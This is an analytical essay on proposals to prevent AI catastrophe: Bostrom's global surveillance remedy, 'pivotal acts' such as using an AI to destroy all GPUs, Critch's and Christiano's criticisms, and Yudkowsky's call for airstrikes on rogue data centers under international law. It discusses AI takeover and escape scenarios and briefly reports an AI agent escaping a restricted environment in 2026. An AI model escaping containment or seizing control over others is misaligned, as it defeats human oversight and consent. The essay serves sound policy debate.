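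Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. Whether that is correct depends on how he measures GDP, which he does not say. About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so the system would have cost roughly $1.08 trillion that year. At market exchange rates, world GDP was about $88 trillion, and the share would have been 1.2 percent. Adjusted for purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, world GDP was above $130 trillion, and the share would have been about 0.8 percent.

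The claim therefore holds for 2019 only on the purchasing-power measure. That measure suits the wages of local monitoring staff better than cameras and computers, which countries buy at closer to world prices. The $140 is a hypothetical price rather than an estimate of the system's cost. But the gap between 0.8 and 1.2 percent hardly affects the argument, because many countries spend more than that on their armed forces, and Bostrom thinks that lower spending on crime might cover the whole cost.

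### Where AI fits in

The Panopticon depends on AI because no government could hire enough people to watch billions of video feeds. The paper is mostly about biotechnology and weapons, and Bostrom gives much less attention to AI as a danger. He lists it with biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and a few other technologies that might someday tempt states to use them destructively. In a footnote, he discusses a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take greater risks. He classes this race as Type-2a. At TED he also named artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) as a possible black ball.

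The remedy depends on the type of vulnerability. If only a few companies and states can build superintelligence, Bostrom's argument supports an authority that can control those few, and inspectors could watch chips and researchers without putting a camera on everyone else. But the number of possible builders may grow. By one estimate, algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, which would reduce them by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. If the trend lasted that long, and if MIRI is right that any superintelligence built with present techniques would kill everyone, the danger would move toward Type-1. A permanent ban might then require surveillance close to the Panopticon. Encryption would offer no protection, since the tags would record what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

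Applying the argument to AI in this way is a problem because Bostrom's case for policing covers acts that a very large supermajority strongly opposes, such as blowing up a city. Many researchers want to build superintelligence and expect it to cure diseases and make people richer. They do not belong to the apocalyptic residual, and they are far more numerous than one person in a million. Using surveillance to stop them would settle an ongoing disagreement by force, which is harder to justify than stopping a murderer.

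### Whether Bostrom advocates surveillance

Some journalists read the paper as recommending mass surveillance. Futurism reported in 2019 that Bostrom considered it necessary to prevent technology from destroying humanity. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell ran a similar story titled *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He calls his argument a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, which other reasons could outweigh, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks while he builds the case, because he considers them well known. Those he lists later include that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let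 an intolerant majority control every part of life, and that a world government that fell into bad hands might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. According to Amara, he said at TED that both mass surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides" and "massive risks".

Bostrom is cautious, but parts of the paper go beyond neutral analysis. In a box of policy implications at the front, he writes that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention exists. He also argues against waiting, because building the system would take many years, but within days of a laboratory result being published, a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. He therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of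 it unused, which he admits would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

If the Panopticon has to exist before the first attack, governments would have to build it while most people still saw no need for it, which would make consent harder to obtain. Bostrom expects the public to support it after terrorists have destroyed several cities, but he doubts that people will support strong measures without such clear evidence. He also notes that one superpower could, in theory, prevent devastation by becoming dominant and imposing a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He does not endorse that outcome, but nothing in his hypothesis rules it out, whereas Hardin required the majority of those affected to agree to their own coercion.

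Bostrom should probably be read as arguing that preventing devastation should count in favor of surveillance when people debate it, not as advocating the Panopticon itself. Unlike Ehrlich, he did not press any government to act. Still, a politician who already wanted more surveillance could find much in the paper to quote.

### Three objections

One common objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) first questions the hypothesis's premises. She points out that the threat comes only from people who have the motive, knowledge and means all at once, and that terrible attacks have remained rare even though some already seem possible. Some violent groups also have goals that governments could partly satisfy by negotiation.

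Bostrom can answer that present rarity is weak evidence about a technology far easier to use than any that exists. The cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. His Type-2 cases do not require malice. The reply shows that the hypothesis could be true but not how likely it is, and how much surveillance anyone should accept depends on that probability.

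A more serious objection is that surveillance might create the kind of disaster it is supposed to prevent. Bostrom told UnHerd in 2023 that a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe, if it were bad enough. He contrasted this with collapses of civilization from which people might recover after hundreds or thousands of years. By that standard, a permanent tyranny would be worse than some of the disasters that meet his 2019 threshold, so a government could save more than a billion lives with the Panopticon and still leave humanity worse off in the long run.

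Surveillance might also produce more of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims against humanity. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the earth. Stricter surveillance could radicalize more people, and governments might respond by tightening it further. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it, and Ćirković calls for more research.

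Bostrom suggests two protections: a system could require permission from several independent bodies before it operated, and it could release only the information that a decision-maker legitimately needed. He also thinks that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. He admits that such a system might still increase the risk of totalitarianism, but says this could be worth accepting. Whether it is depends on how likely surveillance is to prevent a catastrophe and how likely it is to cause a lasting tyranny. Bostrom doesn't estimate either probability.

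Others object that cheaper, targeted measures would provide much of the same protection. Bostrom agrees that governments should probably start with these. At TED he suggested that four or five centers in the world could make DNA to order, instead of every laboratory owning a DNA synthesis machine, so that governments would have only a few places to control if they ever had to. Bostrom and van der Merwe also propose giving the Biological Weapons Convention more money and powers of verification. These measures would affect thousands of scientists instead of billions of citizens, and a government could reverse them fairly easily.

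Ćirković would go further and map which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers could find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can tell which parts of a car are likely to fail without monitoring every one. A detailed map might also help attackers by showing them where to look. Bostrom notes in another context that assessing risks can spread dangerous information.

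Bostrom replies that all targeted measures cover only some scenarios and may not last. That is true, but he rejected the milder remedies one at a time because none was a general solution. Several partial remedies together could reduce the danger a good deal without being a general solution, and a society might reasonably accept the remaining risk to avoid the Panopticon. His argument is strongest for an invention that nobody foresees and anyone can use, and weaker for dangers that people can already identify. Those who fear superintelligence believe it is a danger of the second kind.

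### Bostrom's later statements

In 2021, after describing both remedies, Bostrom and van der Merwe wrote that "None of this seems very appealing". They again declined to judge the overall balance, but ended by telling anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes might be the only way to stabilize civilization.

By 2023 Bostrom was talking more about AI as a tool of oppression. He told UnHerd that governments already collected enormous amounts of data but could do little with it, and that AI would let them work out what each citizen thought of the leader and send each one personalized propaganda. A sufficiently powerful regime might make itself immune to overthrow.

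In the same interview, he said that people should be somewhat more concerned about AI than they were, but he had begun to worry that concern might go too far and lead to a permanent ban. He preferred superintelligence to arrive before radical advances in biotechnology and nanotechnology, because a successful AI could handle the dangers of both. If each of the three carried a hypothetical 10 percent chance of extinction, facing them one after another would give a total risk of about 27 percent. Facing AI first would keep the total near 10 percent if it then removed the other dangers. Bostrom added that the real choice was more complicated, since people also needed time to prepare for AI.

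Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of existing people count. Under many of his assumptions, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Häggström, who fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65, called the paper accelerationist and the position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a note at the top of the paper's online version, Bostrom wrote that he had left out the aim of minimizing existential risk, and that a judgment about the best timeline overall would have to consider other important factors.

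In 2019, Bostrom had already allowed for something like the 2026 argument, so it is less of a reversal than it may seem. A footnote in the vulnerable world paper describes a "bleeding world", in which delay is very harmful because people are dying of old age while they wait for technologies that might save them.

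## Pivotal acts, in which one developer stops all the others

A pivotal act is an action, usually by the first developer of powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Bostrom noted that a dominant superpower could, in theory, impose safety on everyone else. In a pivotal act, the first developer to build a powerful AI and keep it under control takes this role, and that developer could be a private company.

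### What counts as a pivotal act

The term comes from *Pivotal act*, an entry Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI alignment. The entry defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky made the definition this strict because he expected people to stretch the term. For example, a researcher who wanted a grant might argue that a paper on driverless cars and unemployment would help the economy, which would calm relations between countries, which would make an AI arms race less likely. The definition excludes such long chains of small influences.

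Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck that contains a few aces. Each ace is a superintelligence, red if the outcome is good and black if it is a catastrophe. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis are ordinary cards, because the dealing goes on as before. A card that raised the share of red aces in the deck from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

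Some of the pivotal acts on Arbital's list would not involve stopping anyone. For example, an AI might copy the brains of fifty researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times human speed, so they could do a century of alignment research in less than four days. Another act on the list is to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with only "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". Yudkowsky does not say who would decide what was acceptable. He considers a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies a borderline case; this is roughly Bostrom's remedy.

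Yudkowsky at first used "pivotal" both for events that would ruin the world and for events that would save it. By late 2021 researchers were using it only for the good ones, and the Arbital entry now defines it that way. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* describes discussions of the term that its author first heard in 2020, and suggests that most people in them had picked it up from context without reading the definition. The dispute that followed was mainly about using AI to shut down other developers by force.

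### Why the first developer would have to act

MIRI (2017) argued that humanity would need a long, stable period to decide what it wanted, since anyone who hurried to impose a vision of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Somebody would first have to carry out such an act to end what MIRI called the "acute risk period", with the aim of gaining this time rather than ruling. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was for one well-run project to build an aligned AI with only the abilities needed for the job, and to use it to develop a technology that would remove the danger.

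Five years later, in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argued for a pivotal act in more detail. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. Weaker and weaker groups would follow as algorithms improved, so a pause by the large developers alone would only postpone the danger.

Even if a careful developer aligns its own system, a careless competitor can still build an unaligned one. The careful developer's system therefore has to be able to stop the competitor, which a system too weak to do any harm could not do. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but that building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory, his usual example of a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later.

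Yudkowsky then argues that no gentle measure could stop every other developer: "There are no pivotal weak acts." If an easy and harmless way existed, people could use it now without waiting for advanced AI. He says they have not found one because the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who would stop them. An AI that could overcome them would, in his view, have to be powerful enough to kill everyone if it were badly aligned. He compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents this.

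On this argument, the first developer able to act safely must act soon. But Yudkowsky did not think anyone was on course to reach that point. He mostly used the idea of a pivotal act to test alignment proposals, many of which he thought would not work on a system that could shut down every GPU in the world.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". A developer's AI would build microscopic robots (nanomachines) to spread across the earth, find the chips and destroy them. He says he does not advocate this. The nanomachines would have to work in an extremely complicated environment without hurting people or wrecking vital equipment, and aligning an AI to manage that would be needlessly difficult. He offers the example as a slight overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take.

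He also had a rhetorical reason for choosing "burn all GPUs". He believes that every known pivotal act is outside the Overton window, the range of ideas the public is willing to consider, and that people would be outraged if he named one he favored. If people object to burning all GPUs, he can truthfully answer that he would not do it. He has said in online discussion that he can see an easier pivotal act, but he has not described it.

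Nobody can estimate how many people an undisclosed act would hurt, or whether it would work. Ehrlich's plan for India was brutal, but he said which men he wanted to sterilize, so his critics could hold him accountable for a specific proposal.

The word "act" is also misleading, because destroying the chips once would not be enough. Companies would rebuild their factories, and better algorithms might eventually let developers use ordinary processors instead. Chip designers could learn how the nanomachines identified chips and disguise their products. The first developer would therefore have to act as a police force, finding and destroying computers for as long as the danger lasted. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that nanomachines able to melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or let their owner threaten to.

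### The harm done by planning it

Earlier in 2022, before *AGI Ruin* appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Critch had published a criticism of the whole approach. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought that the first company with powerful AI should forcibly shut down the others, and many more who joked about it without making clear whether they meant it. He had in mind methods such as hacking into competitors' systems, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns against them and threatening to do any of these things. He mainly argued that a company with such a plan would do harm long before carrying it out.

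The plan would be hard to keep secret, since employees move between companies. Competitors who heard of it would fear for their property and even their safety, because a raid on their equipment might go wrong. Critch (2022) adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that they would become more desperate to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own. The plan would then speed up the race it was meant to end, leaving everyone less time for the alignment work the plan depends on.

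The company would also have to hire people willing to break into other firms and violate national borders. Critch thinks a chief executive would find such employees unnerving. One of them might decide the company itself was the danger and leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive. New recruits who had doubts would arouse suspicion, and a team that finally had a powerful system would feel pressure to use it before anybody could stop them.

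*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Christiano points out that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be correct to see it as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how forcefully they would respond.

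When a reader suggested to Yudkowsky that the nearest authority would arrest the team and use its AI for other purposes, he agreed that there was an unsolved political problem. He did not expect the owners of any leading laboratory, or their governments, to knowingly go along with a pivotal act. He could more easily imagine Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore, and he found even that easier to imagine than anyone aligning the AI. The reader answered that a major power would be tempted to take the AI from so small a country. The threat of seizure gives a developer a reason to act in secret, which would prevent people from consenting to the act.

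### Many steps instead of one

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AI could kill everyone, that someone will probably build a dangerous system if the world allows it, and that no weak act by a single developer would prevent this. But he does not think it follows that the first developer has to prevent it alone. Before a company had an AI capable of disabling its competitors, it would probably have others that could do surprising things. It could show these to influential people who had doubted the danger, and those people could help bring in regulation.

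Critch therefore distinguishes a pivotal act from a pivotal outcome, which many people and institutions could bring about in stages. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet would become far more secure and a network of devices would emit electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed parts of it. He thinks a process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would alarm fewer people, though he does not predict that it would succeed.

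Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet or a reckless national project. But he objects to AI companies being the ones who prepare to do it.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what violence they would inflict on countries that refused, and whether they would send drones to kill political leaders who resisted. "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary," he wrote. Other readers warned that the software that detected rogue AI might itself be open to hacking, and that a false alarm about a computer in China or Russia could lead a US-based system to attack another country.

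Yudkowsky is right that the immune system would need coercion. A network that destroys computers everywhere would have to do so in countries that never agreed to it, and Critch does not explain how it would. But how such a system is established matters even if the result is the same. If several governments have to approve each stage, any of them can refuse, their legislatures can change course and their courts can hear from people whose property was destroyed. A company acting alone would face none of these checks. Yudkowsky's complaint about vagueness also applies to his own position, since he will not name the act he thinks most feasible.

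The main weakness in Critch's position is that a process requiring many governments is slow. Such a process is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster is more likely to happen during the negotiations. If a careless competitor is six months behind, the process might be too slow to help. His account of what the plan would do to a company is also a prediction, since he believed that no successful laboratory had adopted it, but it is plausible because it relies only on ordinary facts about how competitors and employees behave.

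Yudkowsky shows that aligning one system is not enough if other developers can keep building, but to conclude that the first developer must stop them, he must also assume that governments will not act in time even when they see strong evidence. Christiano says that this assumption requires extreme confidence about politics, and that Yudkowsky does not know enough about government to justify it. Christiano expects aligned AI to lower the risk in several smaller ways, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly and taking up opportunities that a rogue system could otherwise use to grow.

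Some evidence from 2026 favors Christiano and Critch. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a restricted environment. The company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. So a warning changed a leading developer's behavior without anyone forcing it, though a pause by one company is much less than Yudkowsky's argument requires.

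### Attempts to rescue or replace the idea

In 2025 a campaigner for public awareness of AI risk argued that the traditional idea of a pivotal act focuses too much on hardware and too little on people and power. If an AI destroyed everyone's GPUs without explaining why, people would want to make new ones and would rebel against whoever prevented them. The AI would then have to suppress humanity indefinitely, and destroying the chips would be only a minor part of its rule.

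The campaigner proposed that the first aligned superintelligence should demonstrate its abilities, explain the danger to the public and then switch itself off. It would harm nobody and try hard not to break any laws. People could then decide for themselves whether to regulate AI.

This version is far less coercive, but a developer would still have to build and run a superintelligence without asking the people it might kill, and if the alignment failed, those people would never get to decide anything. Other developers would also still continue if the public watched the demonstration and voted against regulation. Yudkowsky had already dismissed a similar idea in *AGI Ruin*, where he said that using AI to improve public debate would be "cool" but would not stop the next developer. A superintelligence would also probably be very persuasive, so it would be hard to tell whether people had chosen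 freely after listening to one.

MIRI has moved away from relying on a single project. MIRI (2025) wrote in September that even if one project worked under tight international controls while every other was banned, by far the most likely result would be that everyone died. Developers can't safely use the first system to stop the others if nobody can align it. MIRI now focuses on an international ban, which the *Summary* of its draft treaty outlines.

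### How the laboratories would use a lead

The large AI companies talk about using a lead over others, although mostly through governments. In May 2026 Anthropic said it hoped democracies would secure "a commanding lead" over China by 2028. It supported limits on chip exports and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Governments would impose both measures under law, and the measures would slow Chinese developers without disabling them.

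Anthropic's Amodei had gone further in a January essay. According to The Decoder, he favored using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", as long as democracies did not become more like their adversaries in the process. He was more hesitant about autonomous weapons because he worried that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". A pivotal act is an extreme case of this, since a handful of employees could decide for the whole world.

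By September he was describing a lead mainly as time that companies could use to be cautious. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as saying that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, above all China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that their calls for a slowdown were an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor.

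OpenAI's proposal of 30 November depends on agreement among the companies. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want laboratories to accept shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's statement of its aims also says that it does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". None of these proposals would have a company disable its competitors.

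### Authority, consent and the way back

A pivotal act that burned GPUs would coerce everyone who owns or depends on the chips, including universities, hospitals and governments that had no plans to build a superintelligence. At a minimum, it would destroy their property. It could also kill people if a hospital's systems failed or a country treated the destruction as an act of war and retaliated.

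This proposal has the least outside authorization of them all. In 2017, MIRI listed seven conditions for an adequate project, including good security, "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. It did not think any existing project met them all. The conditions concern the character and competence of the people in charge, and none requires permission from a legislature, a court or anyone else. Even Sanjay Gandhi, who held no office, worked through a state whose voters eventually removed his mother's government. People who lost their computers to a pivotal act could not vote out the company responsible, and most would live in other countries.

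The developer would also have to decide for itself that the forecast of extinction was correct, that its competitors were too careless to be trusted, and that its own AI was safe. It would stand to gain from the last two conclusions, because acting on them would leave it as the only AI company.

Errors in these estimates could do enormous harm. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal task if it had less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That makes sense if extinction is otherwise nearly certain. With 8 billion people alive, a 90 percent risk of extinction means 7.2 billion expected deaths. A 10 percent risk, the figure that many other experts give, means 800 million. An AI with a 49 percent chance of killing at least a billion people means at least 490 million expected deaths, and about 3.9 billion if its failure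 would kill everyone. Someone who accepted the lower estimate of extinction risk could therefore reasonably refuse a gamble that Yudkowsky would take, but a pivotal act would give them no chance to do so.

If the forecast turned out to be wrong, factories could make new chips, but only with the developer's permission. MIRI wanted the halt to end once humanity knew how to proceed safely. But the developer would decide when that was, and by then nobody else could overrule it.

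## Airstrikes on data centers in Yudkowsky's 2023 article

In an article for TIME on March 29, 2023, nine months after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asked governments, rather than an AI developer, to stop everyone from building superintelligence. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought the pause would be better than nothing but did not sign the letter. He believed making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

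### What Yudkowsky asked for

Yudkowsky first called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wrote that if the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. He considered one exemption, for AI trained only on problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

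Countries would also shut down their large GPU clusters and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. The cap would fall over the years to offset better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, regulators would have to divide the cap by 243 within five years to keep permitted models from becoming more capable. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would drop to about 4 × 10²¹, which sixteen H100 chips running at typical efficiency could reach in about a week. Sixteen chips fit in a closet, so they would be harder to target from the air than a warehouse-sized data center.

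Yudkowsky called for multinational agreements to keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, and for governments to track every GPU sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, he wrote, the member countries should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Their diplomats should make clear that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of one to stop large training runs.

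Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do any of this. In a note he added two days later, he called it a last resort that he doubted humanity had, and said he expected everyone to die.

### What critics said he wanted

Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* summarized the article as saying that Yudkowsky preferred a greater risk of nuclear war to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot. This misstated his concern, which was AI smarter than humans, not GPT-4. A writer for Vice objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical threat from AI more than the likelihood that his remedy would cause a nuclear war. Others claimed that he wanted to drop nuclear weapons on data centers, or on countries that refused to sign.

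Yudkowsky replied that the strike would use conventional weapons, even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, and that the nuclear risk would come from that retaliation. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first and saw no reason to break it. His original wording is consistent with this, since it never mentions a nuclear strike by the coalition. But he had ranked the danger from AI above that of "a full nuclear exchange" without explaining who might start one, and a hurried reader could easily have assumed he meant the coalition.

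The phrase "bombing datacenters" has long bothered Yudkowsky. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) points out that he never used it and accuses those who put it in quotation marks of lying. The phrase describes the method accurately, because an airstrike is a bombing, but it leaves out that governments would do the bombing to defend a ban already in force, after diplomacy had failed. He contrasts such a strike with a man driving a truck bomb into one data center in his own country while all the others keep running.

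Yudkowsky has been more candid than many of his defenders about the harm his proposal could cause. The day after the article appeared, he wrote in a note that an effective treaty might mean sanctions that starve families, or a war that kills people outright. He added that threatening these things is morally not very different from doing them, even if the threat works and is never carried out. He wanted opponents to be able to argue openly that his treaty was not worth the force it would require.

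### Why the threat would have to be explicit

A threat deters only if the other side knows about it and believes it. Yudkowsky argues that wars often start because one government misjudges what will make another fight. He cites a historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took the polite language of British warnings as a sign of weakness, and a similar account of Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. A coalition that intended to bomb any unmonitored GPU cluster but said so only vaguely might therefore end up in a war that a plain warning would have prevented.

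The United States, Britain and China might believe that a Russian computing cluster could kill everyone, while Russia believes that they would back down if it threatened nuclear retaliation. The two sides could then stumble into a nuclear war even if the forecast of extinction is false. Yudkowsky concludes that the allies should state their beliefs and intentions well in advance.

They would also have to convince the target of their motive. His 2026 example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a secret data center, he would have diplomats say, "You are terrifying the United States and China." A government that gives in to a rival seeking an advantage has good reason to expect another demand. If it believes its rivals fear for their lives, it can expect them to be satisfied once the data center closes. It can also believe that they will strike,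 because people who think they are about to die have little to lose by fighting.

Other countries can more easily believe the coalition's motive if the coalition has already given up what it forbids to them, so Yudkowsky's refusal to exempt governments and armed forces is essential to the threat. If the American military kept its own large training program, North Korea would see the same threat as an attempt to protect a monopoly.

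The threat's credibility also depends on how much danger the attackers think they are preventing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strike on a small nuclear power carried a 20 percent chance of retaliation that killed 100 million people, or 20 million expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the strike would save lives on average if the data center had more than a 0.25 percent chance of causing extinction. If the target were Russia, and retaliation, still at a 20 percent chance, led to a war that killed 5 billion people, the expected deaths would rise to 1 billion and the threshold to 12.5 percent.

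MIRI's leadership might accept both strikes. Someone who put the overall risk at 10 percent would accept the first and reject the second. Even these comparisons overstate the case for the strikes, because any single data center would account for only part of the overall risk, and the survivors might rebuild it. However, people who care greatly about future generations would consider extinction far worse than 8 billion deaths, which would strengthen the case. Russian leaders could make the same calculations, and would probably doubt a threat from governments that had not fully accepted MIRI's forecast.

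### Escalation, false alarms and countries that never agreed

Critics of the article asked Americans to imagine the positions reversed. If Xi Jinping announced that AI was about to kill everyone and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or have its data centers bombed, the US government would almost certainly refuse. It would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite more ultimatums. It might also hide its data centers and speed up its research. After six months, China would have to back down in public or risk a nuclear war.

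Yudkowsky's scenario differs from the critics' example because the United States and China would be on the same side and would have shut down their own clusters. A small country that defied both would be in a much weaker position than the United States is in that example. But Yudkowsky also wants the policy to work if Russia stays out, and the critics' example fits that case well because Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads.

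The record on nuclear weapons offers some support to both sides. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and did not test a bomb until 2006, so the treaty and related pressure may have slowed a determined government. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex in 1994 but chose to negotiate. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a wider war, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. No government has bombed a nuclear-armed state to enforce an arms control agreement.

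Governments alarmed enough to risk nuclear war would have many other tools. They could cut off a country's chip supply, trade and internet connections, and spend enormous sums on alignment research while they waited. Yudkowsky's later essay puts diplomacy before the strike. These alternatives weaken the case for an early strike more than the case for keeping one in reserve.

The intelligence behind a strike could also be wrong. In 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because it suspected the plant of making an ingredient of nerve gas, but it never proved this. A data center would be harder to judge from outside than a weapons plant, because it gives off heat but no radiation, and the same chips can run a bank's software or train a dangerous model. The article's condition for an attack was intelligence that a country was building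 a GPU cluster, and this might come months before anyone could know the cluster's purpose. A hostile AI that already existed could also forge evidence to set governments against each other. Inspectors could settle many doubtful cases, but a country outside the agreement would have no duty to admit them.

The citizens of the bombed country would not have agreed to the ban. A poor country might build a cluster to look for drugs against a disease that rich countries neglect. Yudkowsky's exemption for biology might have protected the cluster, but he was willing to give up that exemption. The coalition would then be bombing people who had attacked nobody, because of a forecast that those people's government rejected. Yudkowsky thinks it is a sufficient answer that they would have died anyway, along with everyone else, if the forecast is correct. But if it is wrong, the coalition would have killed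 them for nothing, and they could not have voted out any of the governments responsible.

### What international law allows

Yudkowsky relies heavily on the difference between lawful and unlawful force. Within a country, the difference is fairly clear, because a legislature passes a ban and police arrest people who break it. But the airstrike he proposed, by one country on another, would probably be unlawful.

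Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. If bombing a cluster would be illegal, a coalition might therefore break the law merely by announcing that it would do so, which is a problem for a policy that depends on making the threat as clear as possible.

The UN Charter has two main exceptions to its ban on force. The first is that the Security Council can authorize force if it finds a threat to international peace, and it could treat an illegal superintelligence project as such a threat. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The Council could in theory approve a strike on North Korea, but Russia could veto a strike on its own territory.

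The other exception, in Article 51, preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think that a state may also act shortly before an attack begins. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed into New York and burned the ship. In the dispute that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that self-defense required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

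A half-built data center does not meet that standard. Its owners may not intend to harm anyone, and a government with months to plan an air raid has time to deliberate. Supporters of a strike could answer that Webster was thinking of armed men, whose preparations other people can see. A superintelligence might give no warning, so the last safe moment to act could come long before any visible attack. Some lawyers accept a version of this "last chance" reasoning for terrorism and nuclear weapons. Most states have resisted it, because almost any government can claim that a rival will be too dangerous to stop later.

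A treaty among the coalition's members would not make it legal for them to bomb a country that had not signed it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The UN Charter also overrides any agreement that conflicts with it. Yudkowsky conceded in his notes that most agreements bind only the countries that sign them and that his proposal would be "extraordinary". Consent is less of a difficulty among countries that do sign, and MIRI's later draft treaty includes an article on enforcement by force.

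Attackers would also have to follow the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight, regardless of who was right to start. In March 2026, during fighting in the Gulf, Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Legal experts writing in Just Security concluded that Iran had undeniably begun an international armed conflict with each country by bombing it. By the same reasoning, a coalition that bombed a data center in a neutral country would be at war with that country, even if the coalition called the raid enforcement.

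Under that body of law, armed forces may attack only military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) argues that a commercial data center may sometimes qualify if it supports military uses of AI. A laboratory trying to cure cancer with a superintelligence might not qualify, however dangerous its work. The rules were written for attacks on enemies, but Yudkowsky's target might be a civilian company that is not involved in any conflict.

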